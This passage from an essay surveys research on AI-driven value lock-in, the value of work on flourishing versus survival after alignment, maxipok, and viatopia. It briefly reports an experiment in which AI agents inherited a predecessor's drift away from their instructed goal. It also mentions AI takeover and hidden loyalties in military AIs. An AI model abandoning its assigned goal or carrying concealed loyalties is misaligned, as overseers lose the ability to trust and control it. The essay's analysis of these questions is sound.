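Ordinary use of AI might also entrench values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant infers its user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user back towards them. Meanwhile, conditions change, and people gradually learn which values suit the new conditions.

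In a simple case of their equations, where conditions change at a steady rate and everyone in a group moves together, people's values trail behind the best ones by:

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here v is the speed of change, w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the user, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, people trail five times as far behind as they would without assistants. If λ is 0.4, they trail only one and a half times as far. In this simple case, people stay behind but keep moving, and the gap grows without limit only if the assistants never update. Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt, and warn that people may not notice the gap because they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are behind the changes in the world.

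Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider false beliefs. In their model, an AI learns from what people believe and then advises them, and they take its advice as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. With N − 1 people, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if:

(N − 1) × (the AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1

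With 100 people, both kinds of trust need only be slightly above 0.1, where 1 means treating the other's opinion as equal to one's own. The result depends on people not realising where the AI's opinions came from. An AI that told them could weaken the loop, as could fact-checking or anything the AI learned independently. Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions, though in some cases it rose over time. This is some evidence of a feedback loop, but using a narrower range of concepts is very different from having permanently fixed values.

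*Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of the lock-in research group Formation Research, lists other routes, including coups, great-power wars, democratic decline and the growing power of a few AI companies. A commenter thought the list omitted the most important route, in which an AI aligned with the wrong values keeps the world on a poor path, perhaps with something like factory farming on a much larger scale. The founder agreed that this was an important omission.

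### Does history count against it?

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and many other regimes that hoped to last forever have fallen. Finnveden and colleagues reply that states fell because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and internal revolt, and that AI could remove or weaken each of these causes. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot.

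The past also shows some continuity. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should have, cites research that traces differences in people's values today to institutions that disappeared long ago. Still, Finnveden and colleagues say their list of causes is not exhaustive, and an institution that lasted a million years would face many situations that no state has faced. History is therefore weak evidence that lasting institutions are impossible, but the lack of a successful example is a good reason not to be confident in them.

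Competition could also prevent lock-in. The opposite worry, value erosion, remains possible as long as no institution is dominant and attack can beat defence.

### Would an AI's values stay the same?

Current AIs offer limited evidence about drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AIs to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund while messages pressed them to care about emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the newer models held to their goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had them take over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Several continued its drift, and some recognised the right goal but still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

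This suggests a weakness in the self-enforcing constitution. A freshly loaded copy of the original AI has not drifted, but to judge a new case it must learn what has happened since, and it may have to rely on records kept by AIs that have drifted. Giving different copies different accounts of events would help, unless all the accounts came from the same corrupted source.

*Drift No More?* (2025) is more encouraging. In long conversations, models' departures from their instructions levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced them. But conversations are very short compared with the periods in question, and both studies tested models that are now old. The studies show that particular controls can help, but reveal little about what an AI would value after centuries of learning.

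Many people would welcome change that came from reflection. If AIs that thought freely about ethics all reached similar conclusions, as they might if moral realism is true, an institution could preserve different values only by forbidding some lines of thought. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and hope few institutions would do it.

### Can anyone predict so far ahead?

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but a detailed argument about technology that does not exist can still be wrong at many points. It recommends assigning at least a 20 per cent probability to the claim that a society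 could be stable for a trillion years, and expresses much more confidence about millions of years on Earth.

Even if a decision's effects will last, people must know which choice would be better. Sceptics say that the effects of today's actions will fade unless they cause or prevent extinction. Forethought's essay replies that the case for preventing extinction also depends on a judgement about distant civilisations. MacAskill gives a chance of over 50 per cent that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived, and about 50 per cent that aliens would otherwise settle this part of space. If both chances are 50 per cent and independent, this part of space stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Someone who wants to prevent extinction must therefore judge whether humans would do better than their replacements. Opposing an AI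 takeover for the sake of the distant future likewise requires a judgement about whether a human or an AI civilisation would be better.

The reply shows that sceptics should treat these cases consistently, but they could do so by becoming less confident about extinction and AI takeover rather than more confident about everything else. Long-run predictions seem most reliable for simple comparisons, such as between a cruel dictatorship and a society that can correct its mistakes, and much less reliable for the details of a constitution.

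### Could people simply change their minds?

Most early choices could be reversed. A dictator could give up power, owners could trade away their star systems, and voters could repeal a bad law. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal even its founders could never change.

One argument for lock-in is that a small yearly chance of entering a stable state adds up. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, society has a 63 per cent chance of entering one within 1,000 years, and is almost certain to within 10,000. This supports the view that lock-in will happen eventually, but not that it will happen soon. If it took 5,000 years, today's choices might have little effect on the result.

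The argument that early decisions could become permanent depends on AI speeding up change. AI could pack centuries of invention and political upheaval into a few years, so leaders who only wanted to be safe for the rest of their lives would have to make society unusually stable. If change were 100 times as fast, they would face 5,000 years' worth of it in 50 years. Once they had the means to keep society stable for that long, extending it further might take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that people who could live indefinitely would have selfish reasons to hold on to power, and that giving it up could look reckless to anyone who feared what their opponents would do with it. These motives are familiar from history, but it is much less certain that the technology will arrive so quickly.

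### What might be worth locking in

Some outcomes might be worth making permanent. Two countries could agree to align all their military and police AIs with a treaty against war, and each could inspect the other's AIs to verify this. The agreement would not need a world government, and it would save both countries the lives and money they would lose in a war. But inspectors would have to understand an AI's weights well enough to detect a hidden loyalty, which people cannot yet do reliably.

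The technology that makes such promises credible could also make threats credible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a country might irrevocably commit itself to retaliate after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt it too. This could deter an attack, but a false alarm could then set off a disaster that nobody could stop.

There is a strong case for permanently banning weapons that could end civilisation, because it might not survive a single use. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest protecting basic human rights, or making an institution that changes only in ways people endorse, such as through voting or moral reflection. Some stability may even be necessary to stop anyone from locking in something worse. But somebody must decide what counts as a fair vote or genuine reflection, and a mistake in that decision could also be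 lasting.

### Commitments that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends explicitly temporary commitments for decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well. A new law or institution would end after, say, 20 years unless people renewed it. The limit could also be a set amount of computation, so that the review would come sooner if AI sped everything up. MacAskill suggests this for the rights of AIs, the use of space and perhaps the governance of a project to build AGI. Such rules could support viatopia, a state from which society can still steer itself to a near-best future.

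Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. His argument is weaker if people stop dying, though MacAskill suspects that we should treat a person's future self as somebody else over long enough periods. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

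MacAskill admits that people might spend enormous resources competing for influence just before temporary rules come up for renewal. An expiry date also does little if one side has gained control of the armed forces by then, because that side can renew the rules on its own terms. Temporary rules therefore work best when power stays divided until the renewal date.

Time limits also work poorly for anything physically irreversible. A 20-year licence to settle other star systems would have little effect once the probes had left, so Forethought's essay proposes delaying settlement itself. A treaty could require international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the solar system or claimed resources there. Few governments take such rules seriously yet, because they think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely within 10 to 30 years. MacAskill thinks a clause like this could therefore go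 into a new space law without much resistance.

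## How does the assumption change which work matters most?

If early decisions about a world with superintelligence could last, people who care about the distant future have two problems to work on. They can make survival more likely, for instance by preventing an AI takeover, or they can improve the futures in which we survive. Assuming that alignment succeeds sets aside most of the first problem, so the second seems to be nearly all that remains. But working on the second may still not be the best use of their time, because the assumption may be false and the second problem may be much harder to make progress on.

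### Survival times flourishing

If the future is worth almost nothing whenever humanity fails to survive this century, its expected value is simply:

S × F

S is the chance of survival, and F is flourishing as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell derive the formula by dividing the future into this century and all later ones. They assume that nearly all the value lies in the later centuries and that, if we survive this one, nothing we do now changes our chance of surviving the rest. That chance then multiplies the value of every option equally, so they can leave it out without changing which option is best.

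MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for flourishing, which give an expected value of 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as making survival certain.

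The ratio comes from a short formula:

S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F = (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.1) = 4 × 9 = 36

The ratio equals 1 when S and F are equal, so flourishing leaves more room for improvement whenever F is lower than S. The table shows how the ratio changes with other inputs. It also compares the gain from adding one percentage point to S with the gain from adding one to F, and makes the same comparison for closing 1 per cent of the gap between each and 100 per cent. Gains are in units where the best feasible future is worth 1.

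| S | F | Ratio for one extra percentage point | Gain from closing 1% of the survival gap | Gain from closing 1% of the flourishing gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

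For S at 99 per cent and F at 1 per cent, MacAskill and Trammell list gains of 0.0001 and 0.9801. Those are the gains from solving each problem completely, which are a hundred times the gains from closing 1 per cent of each gap, but the ratio of 9,801 is correct either way. They regard ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 as reasonable and settle on about 100. They don't consider the last two rows, which show what a pessimist about AI takeover might believe. Someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of survival, and expects half of the best feasible value if it survives, should think there is nine times as much to gain from raising S as from raising F.

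Assuming that alignment succeeds raises the ratio. If AI takeover accounts for 15 of the 20 points of risk in MacAskill's example, removing it raises the chance of survival to 80/85, or 94 per cent. If flourishing stays at 10 per cent, the ratio then rises from 36 to 144. This is the right figure for comparing work on better futures with, say, preventing pandemics in a world where alignment has succeeded. But it doesn't show whether to work on alignment, because it leaves out the worlds in which that work would have prevented a takeover.

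### How much would extra work achieve?

A large problem is a poor choice if nobody can do anything about it, so people who compare causes often multiply scale by tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars is a much larger proportional increase for a field that has almost nothing than for one that already has billions.

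MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival. Most people don't want to die, and they will probably spend more on preventing catastrophes as the danger becomes obvious. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by a tenth of a percentage point. There is no comparable demand for putting distant galaxies to their best use. Parts of well-known problems can also be neglected. Many people worry about autocracy, for example, but very few study how to prevent military coups that use AI.

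MacAskill and Trammell also guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, and they expect that if their case fails, this will be the reason. The lack of demand that leaves the field empty also makes it hard to win support. It may be easier to tell people about a danger they already want to avoid than to make them care about something new. Some people would also oppose the work out of self-interest, for example if giving AIs rights cost them money. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules about AI rights or outer space need governments to agree, often many of them.

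Timing is a further difficulty. The fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, and superintelligence might arrive before a new field could do the same. MacAskill and Trammell think their neglected areas are more promising if AGI is at least three years away. Some of the problems arise only after AI has begun to speed up its own development. AIs will then be able to do much of the work, and what people write today may be irrelevant or have effects that nobody foresaw. They accept that this can justify heavily discounting the value of working on these problems now, but a problem with enough at stake can still be worth working on after a discount of 90 per cent.

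They give two main reasons for hope. The first is that tractability seldom varies as much as the other factors. If each doubling of resources solves 10 per cent of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. Few problems are that intractable unless they are impossible in principle or nobody can see where to start. The second reason is the history of work on AI takeover. A decade before they wrote, the field had almost no jobs and few projects to fund, and they were very sceptical of it themselves. Basic research and new organisations then made it tractable. The comparison is encouraging, but they chose a field that succeeded, and abandoned attempts to start a field are harder to remember.

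Multiplying these guesses shows how little they settle.

| Ratio of scale | Flourishing 10 times as neglected, 100 times less tractable | Flourishing 100 times as neglected, 10 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 360 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Each figure is the good that an extra dollar or hour does for flourishing, divided by the good it does for survival. MacAskill and Trammell think that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, which would leave flourishing ahead by a factor of about 100. Yet they conclude only that the two are at least comparable. That caution is sensible, because a tractability estimate for work that hardly anyone has tried could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. They advise that people should often choose by personal fit. Whatever the ratio, someone who is good at machine learning and bored by political philosophy will probably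 achieve more on alignment.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Many actions affect both survival and flourishing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Assadi, gives a formula for separating the two effects. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which a person wastes the time or money they could have used, and x marks the action. If a catastrophe leaves the future worth nothing, the action adds:

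(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Suppose an action raises P from 80 to 81 per cent and K from 10 to 11 per cent. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 per cent of the best feasible future, and its trajectory impact is 0.81 × 0.01, or 0.81 per cent. The total, 0.91 per cent, equals (0.81 × 0.11) − (0.80 × 0.10).

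Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule concentrates on the first term. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, not only extinction. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would qualify, so followers of maxipok still have a reason to prevent the worst human takeovers even if alignment succeeds. But the rule gives them no reason to prefer a good outcome to one that is merely OK.

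MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the danger with a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing the value of the future by 5 per cent. If the future's value without that government is set at 1, the government's existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. Someone following Maxipok would choose the government, even though it lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04. If the risk had been 10 per cent, the existential impact would have been +0.10 and the government would have been worth having.

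### Is the future all or nothing?

Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone did. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy. If it were true, the only way to help would be to make the good group of futures more likely. It might be true because surviving societies nearly always end up choosing the best future, or because the upper limit on value is low enough that most of them come close to it, though there are reasons to doubt both explanations. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a third possible reason, that the best use of resources is so much better than the others that any future without it is almost worthless by comparison.

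On that view, a thousand galaxies full of ordinary happiness might be worth less than one galaxy devoted to the best use. MacAskill and Assadi point out that people report extraordinary experiences. Dostoevsky wrote that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that accompanied his epilepsy. But the sensation of light or weight grows much more slowly than its physical cause, and some research suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern.

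They also suggest imagining a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life, and a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten neutral years. Anyone who prefers the certain option implicitly rates the best possible experience at less than a thousand times the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine how good the best possible experience would be. Evolution gave humans more intense pain than joy because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but cannot gain as much in that time. A designed mind might have joys as extreme as our pains. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, rightly, since nobody has any experience of such minds.

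Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the others, different people may control different parts of space. If those who pursue the best use hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future has about 30 per cent of the possible value, which puts it in neither of Dichotomy's two groups. A small change in that share would be a trajectory impact. MacAskill and Assadi add that anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should give some weight to intermediate outcomes, though they admit this argument weakens if far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true.

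In a good objection to *Against Maxipok*, a short forum version of the paper, one commenter argued that if space is divided among a vast number of groups, their differences will average out. The total value would then be hard to influence, and the main task would be to survive until the division. Even if the total is predictable, it could still be low, and changing the kinds of people who receive territory would change the average.

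Another commenter thought that the paper criticises a stronger rule than Bostrom proposed. Bostrom called maxipok "a rule of thumb", which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Replacing it requires showing that people would do better in practice by following another rule. The same commenter found a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible, in which most lasting mistakes reduce the value of the future by more than 90 per cent. Such mistakes would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. Both sides would then want to stop a permanent dictatorship, and would disagree more about how to classify that work than about whether to do it.

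Maxipok also has a political advantage. Another commenter noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or procedures should govern the future. This matters a lot for anyone negotiating a treaty, but less for a researcher choosing what to study.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that one defence of maxipok, that only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects, would support a different rule. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, people should work only to prevent that. An AI takeover need not end the civilisation that humans began, even if it killed every human, because the AIs would carry it on. The defence would therefore give no special importance to alignment, which many of maxipok's followers put first. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people instead work on "grand challenges", events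 where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Extinction risks qualify, and so might the first laws on digital minds.

### Doubts about the inputs

The ratio of 36 depends on where one draws the line between failing to survive and surviving badly. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a failure of survival if its value is almost guaranteed to be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On an unbounded view, a happy civilisation that could never leave the Milky Way would fall far below that threshold, so it would count as a failure of survival.

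Suppose such futures make up half of MacAskill's 80 per cent for survival. Moving them across the line reduces survival to 40 per cent and raises flourishing to about 20 per cent, since the value is now spread over half as many futures. The expected value of the future is still 8 per cent, but the ratio falls from 36 to 2.7. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that AI takeovers and human coups can each fall on either side of their line, and say they couldn't find a better one. The ratio therefore depends on where the line is drawn as well as on the problem itself, which is a good reason to judge particular actions by their total effect.

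Aliens affect the estimate too. If humans would otherwise use resources that aliens could have put to equally good use, humanity adds less to the universe than it seems to. Suppose that aliens would use half of the resources within our reach if we did not exist, that we would split any contested resources evenly with them, and that value grows in proportion to resources. By MacAskill and Trammell's formula, a flourishing of 10 per cent then falls to 7.7 per cent, because the same amount comes off both our expected achievement and the best feasible one:

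(10 − 2.5)/(100 − 2.5) = 7.7%

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that people often overestimate the value of survival work because they consider the total risk over the whole future instead of the risk in the period they can affect, ignore the risks that remain, and neglect how the size of the population would change. An example shows the first two errors. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries. Removing this century's risk raises that to 13 per cent, a much smaller gain than the 20 points one might expect.

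Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is less valuable if the risk is high. In the simplest case, each century that humanity survives has the same value and carries the same risk, r. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then adds an expected 0.01/r centuries to humanity's future. That is one century if r is 1 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century if r is 20 per cent, because another catastrophe is likely to follow soon.

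This does not by itself favour flourishing. A better civilisation that soon destroys itself also achieves little, so high risk in later centuries reduces the value of both kinds of work. The ratio between their values stays the same as long as later risk doesn't depend on which one people choose. But the case for putting the distant future so far ahead of people alive today may disappear. This argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary, as it would be if aligned superintelligence could bring the risk close to zero for good.

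### Planning inside an assumption

People often make plans based on assumptions. A couple selling their house can sensibly discuss where to live if the sale goes through, provided they don't sign a new lease before they have a buyer.

The value of a project that helps only if alignment succeeds has to be multiplied by the probability that it does. A project that would raise flourishing by one percentage point if we survive, and do nothing otherwise, adds 0.8 points to the expected value of the future if survival has an 80 per cent chance and 0.1 points if it has a 10 per cent chance. Someone comparing two such projects can skip this step, since it reduces both equally, but it is necessary when comparing one of them with alignment research.

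It is a mistake to rely on the assumption when judging an action that affects whether it is true. Suppose a government believes it would use superintelligence better than its rivals would, and decides to race them. Racing would raise flourishing from 10 to 12 per cent but lower the chance of survival from 80 to 60 per cent. The expected value of the future would fall from 8 to 7.2 per cent, although someone who took survival for granted would see an improvement of a fifth. The gain in flourishing adds 1.2 points (the trajectory impact, 0.6 × 0.02), while the lower chance of survival subtracts 2 points (the existential impact, −0.2 × 0.10).

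In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned against a related habit. He thought humanity would almost certainly lose control of AI, and he had noticed that people responded to unpleasant facts of this kind by assuming they were false, since everyone was doomed anyway if they were true. Yudkowsky objected that people seldom do this only once. They assume away the next unpleasant fact too, and don't keep count. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 3 per cent.

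He also thought that such plans tend to do harm in the real world, because the people making them have stopped looking at it. He expected the surviving worlds to be mostly ones where people kept facing their actual situation and were ready to use good luck that nobody had predicted. He advised people to improve the odds of survival, however poor, and to measure progress by how many times they had doubled those odds, which he called dying with dignity.

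Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy but disliked the slogan. His reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows a term from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win. A good player looks for them and plays as though one will come. Ladish did not want people to bet everything on an unlikely but comforting assumption. But he expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thought it was reasonable to work on one of them even if the others would probably fail.

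That is the strongest argument for working on the period after alignment. If alignment has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a great future has a 10 per cent chance once alignment succeeds, the chance of both is 1 per cent, and doubling either chance doubles it. People can therefore work on the second part without assuming that the first is easy. Commenters replied to Ladish that card players know what is in their deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so someone who feels sure there is only one may ruin the others while pursuing it. One commenter added that very damaging plans are much easier to think of than successful ones, so even a few reckless readers could do more harm than many careful ones do good.

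Both warnings apply to people who assume that alignment succeeds. If it fails, research on fair voting between humans and AIs does little harm, but giving one company a decisive lead because it has good intentions could do a lot of harm, since the company's AI might not share those intentions.

### Which arrival date should people plan for?

How good the future would be if takeover is avoided also affects how people should work on preventing it. In 2026, researchers at Forethought compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They point out that the benefit of preventive work, the existential impact in the formula above, is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would then be. People often argue that the earliest date deserves the most attention, because the field is small, time is short and a given effort counts for more, but the researchers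 note that this argument considers only the reduction in risk.

Two of them separately estimated this second factor by breaking it down into a series of conditions that a near-best future must meet. The table gives one researcher's estimates. Each figure assumes that no AI takeover has occurred and that the conditions in the rows above have been met.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
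| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and combine their views well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The researcher gave 14 per cent for 2045, but the four figures multiply to 16. The other researcher's totals were much lower, at about 4, 7 and 4 per cent, mainly because that researcher thought it far less likely that people with good enough values would hold power. Both gave 2035 the highest total. If AI research is automated very early, they worry most about a small group seizing power during a change too sudden for institutions to respond to. If it is automated very late, they expect authoritarian governments, above all China's, to have more influence.

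On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. If both dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario. The researchers think experienced people who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it takes time to set up new organisations and train staff, so the researchers suggest that funders plan for dates nearer 2035.

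For people who want to improve the future beyond preventing takeover, the second term of the formula matters more. Their work helps only if there is no takeover, which the researchers expect to be more likely on later dates, when more people will have worked on safety for longer. The researchers tentatively recommend that these people plan for dates like 2045, but note that the AI safety community may have less influence over AI developers by then.

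Both researchers admit that their numbers are guesses, and one called several of them illegible. Their agreement is weak evidence, since they work together and one mentions borrowing an argument from the other. The method is more useful than the results because it shows that someone who cares only about preventing takeover still needs a view about what would follow, which determines which takeovers are most valuable to prevent.

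### What people in the field said in 2026

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees beforehand, in February, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had yet adopted it. Half of the respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2033. Respondents also estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent.

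Subtracting these figures from 100 does not give the chance of survival. Some respondents pointed out that the future might still be good even if humans permanently lost power, for example if they deliberately handed power to successors who shared many of their values.

The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Humans using AI to seize power scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Better futures work scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, which is close to no change.

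The answers behind that last average differed by when respondents expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. This fits the view that neglected areas need time to produce results, but people who expected AGI soon also tended to put the overall risk somewhat higher, which could explain the difference just as well. When the organisers asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent included technical safety research in their three picks. It came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy.

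Critics questioned how much the results show. One said the organisers had selected attendees partly for agreement with a particular circle of thinkers, and had recommended memos in which prominent members of that circle argued for more work on human takeover. This critic estimated that the invitees represented roughly 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and argued that polling them afterwards would mostly repeat what they had just read. An organiser accepted that the group was selected, but replied that the platform soon ranked memos by attendees' votes and that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos, though the organiser lacked full data on this.

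Another critic listed groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, and doubted that the survey included their leading thinkers. People who consider AGI distant or existential risk small were also unlikely to attend such a summit. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that many people who already work on existential risk want more attention on what aligned AI might be used for, but poor evidence that experts in general agree.

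The main question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another. Others may have wanted nearly every problem to get more resources, and given the highest scores to those that had the least. For them, a low score for misaligned AI could just mean that it already received more than the other problems.

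## What can be done about the period after alignment, and when?

Most proposals for the period after alignment call for starting work before then, because some options may be lost before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. MacAskill wants society to aim for a state from which it can later choose well, and to act early on a few decisions that could set its course. Others think only a halt in AI development would leave enough time. Governments have also begun to state aims, though these mainly concern loss of control.

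### A good place to stop on the way

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a viatopia, a stage from which society can still find its way to a near-best future. He thinks a society can put itself in a good position before it knows what the best future is, just as people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where they are going.

Utopians describe an ideal society and aim straight for it. MacAskill objects that past utopias now look quite dystopian, and he expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. Others prefer to fix the most urgent problem and then the next, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and Kevin Kelly called "protopianism". MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. Someone who only fixes the most urgent problem has no way to decide, for example,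 whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever their other goals. MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would have the equivalents for a whole society, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low risks of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win, and be hard to overturn. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compared the idea to the US Constitutional Convention, which established a way of deliberating and left later generations free to experiment.

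MacAskill calls his list provisional, and it may be too vague to guide action. It includes both abundance, which is a reason to speed up AI, and low risk, which is a reason to slow it down. The list therefore does not settle whether to speed up or slow down, which is the choice he says protopianism cannot settle. Keeping options open can also conflict with stability. Since nobody can yet describe a near-best future, nobody could be sure their society was on track for one.

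Viatopia does, however, rule out a rush to claim other galaxies and a permanent constitution based on today's values, even if that constitution solved an urgent problem. A commenter on MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argued that people agree more about what they want to avoid than about what they want to seek. If so, viatopia is most useful as a list of things to avoid.

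### How long would people need to reflect?

MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier promoted the "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and takes its time to work out what to do with the future. MacAskill now treats it as one possible viatopia. Another is a "grand bargain" that divides the universe's resources among different value systems.

Robin Hanson doubts that people could prevent major changes for so long. He argues that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related criticism that, to make itself safe, humanity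 would almost certainly have to make irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement before it had reflected on them as intended.

Both difficulties shrink if reflection is short. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI could help people make more progress in a few years than they would in 1,000 years without it. One reader replied that each step of reasoning might be wrong, so people who think for a long time without trying anything are likely to go astray. This reader wanted people to reflect and expand at the same time, which would give them experience to learn from, but some of the experiments would be hard to undo.

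In Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), Stefan Torges argues that AI can speed up only part of the long reflection. AI can discover facts quickly, and people can defer to it on those facts. But telling people what they would value after long reflection does not make them value it. If an AI told you that, with enough thought, you would care above all about a particular crystalline structure, you still wouldn't care about it. Torges thinks you could come to care only by living through the change, which takes something like a human lifetime.

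People could finish reflecting in months by handing the decision to simulations of their wiser selves. But after thousands of years of simulated thought, those selves might want a world that the people living in it would neither understand nor like. Torges allows an exception if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who understands them. Otherwise, a society has to either delegate most of its reflection or keep the peace for generations while it reflects, and Hanson's objection applies fully to the second option.

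### The character of AI

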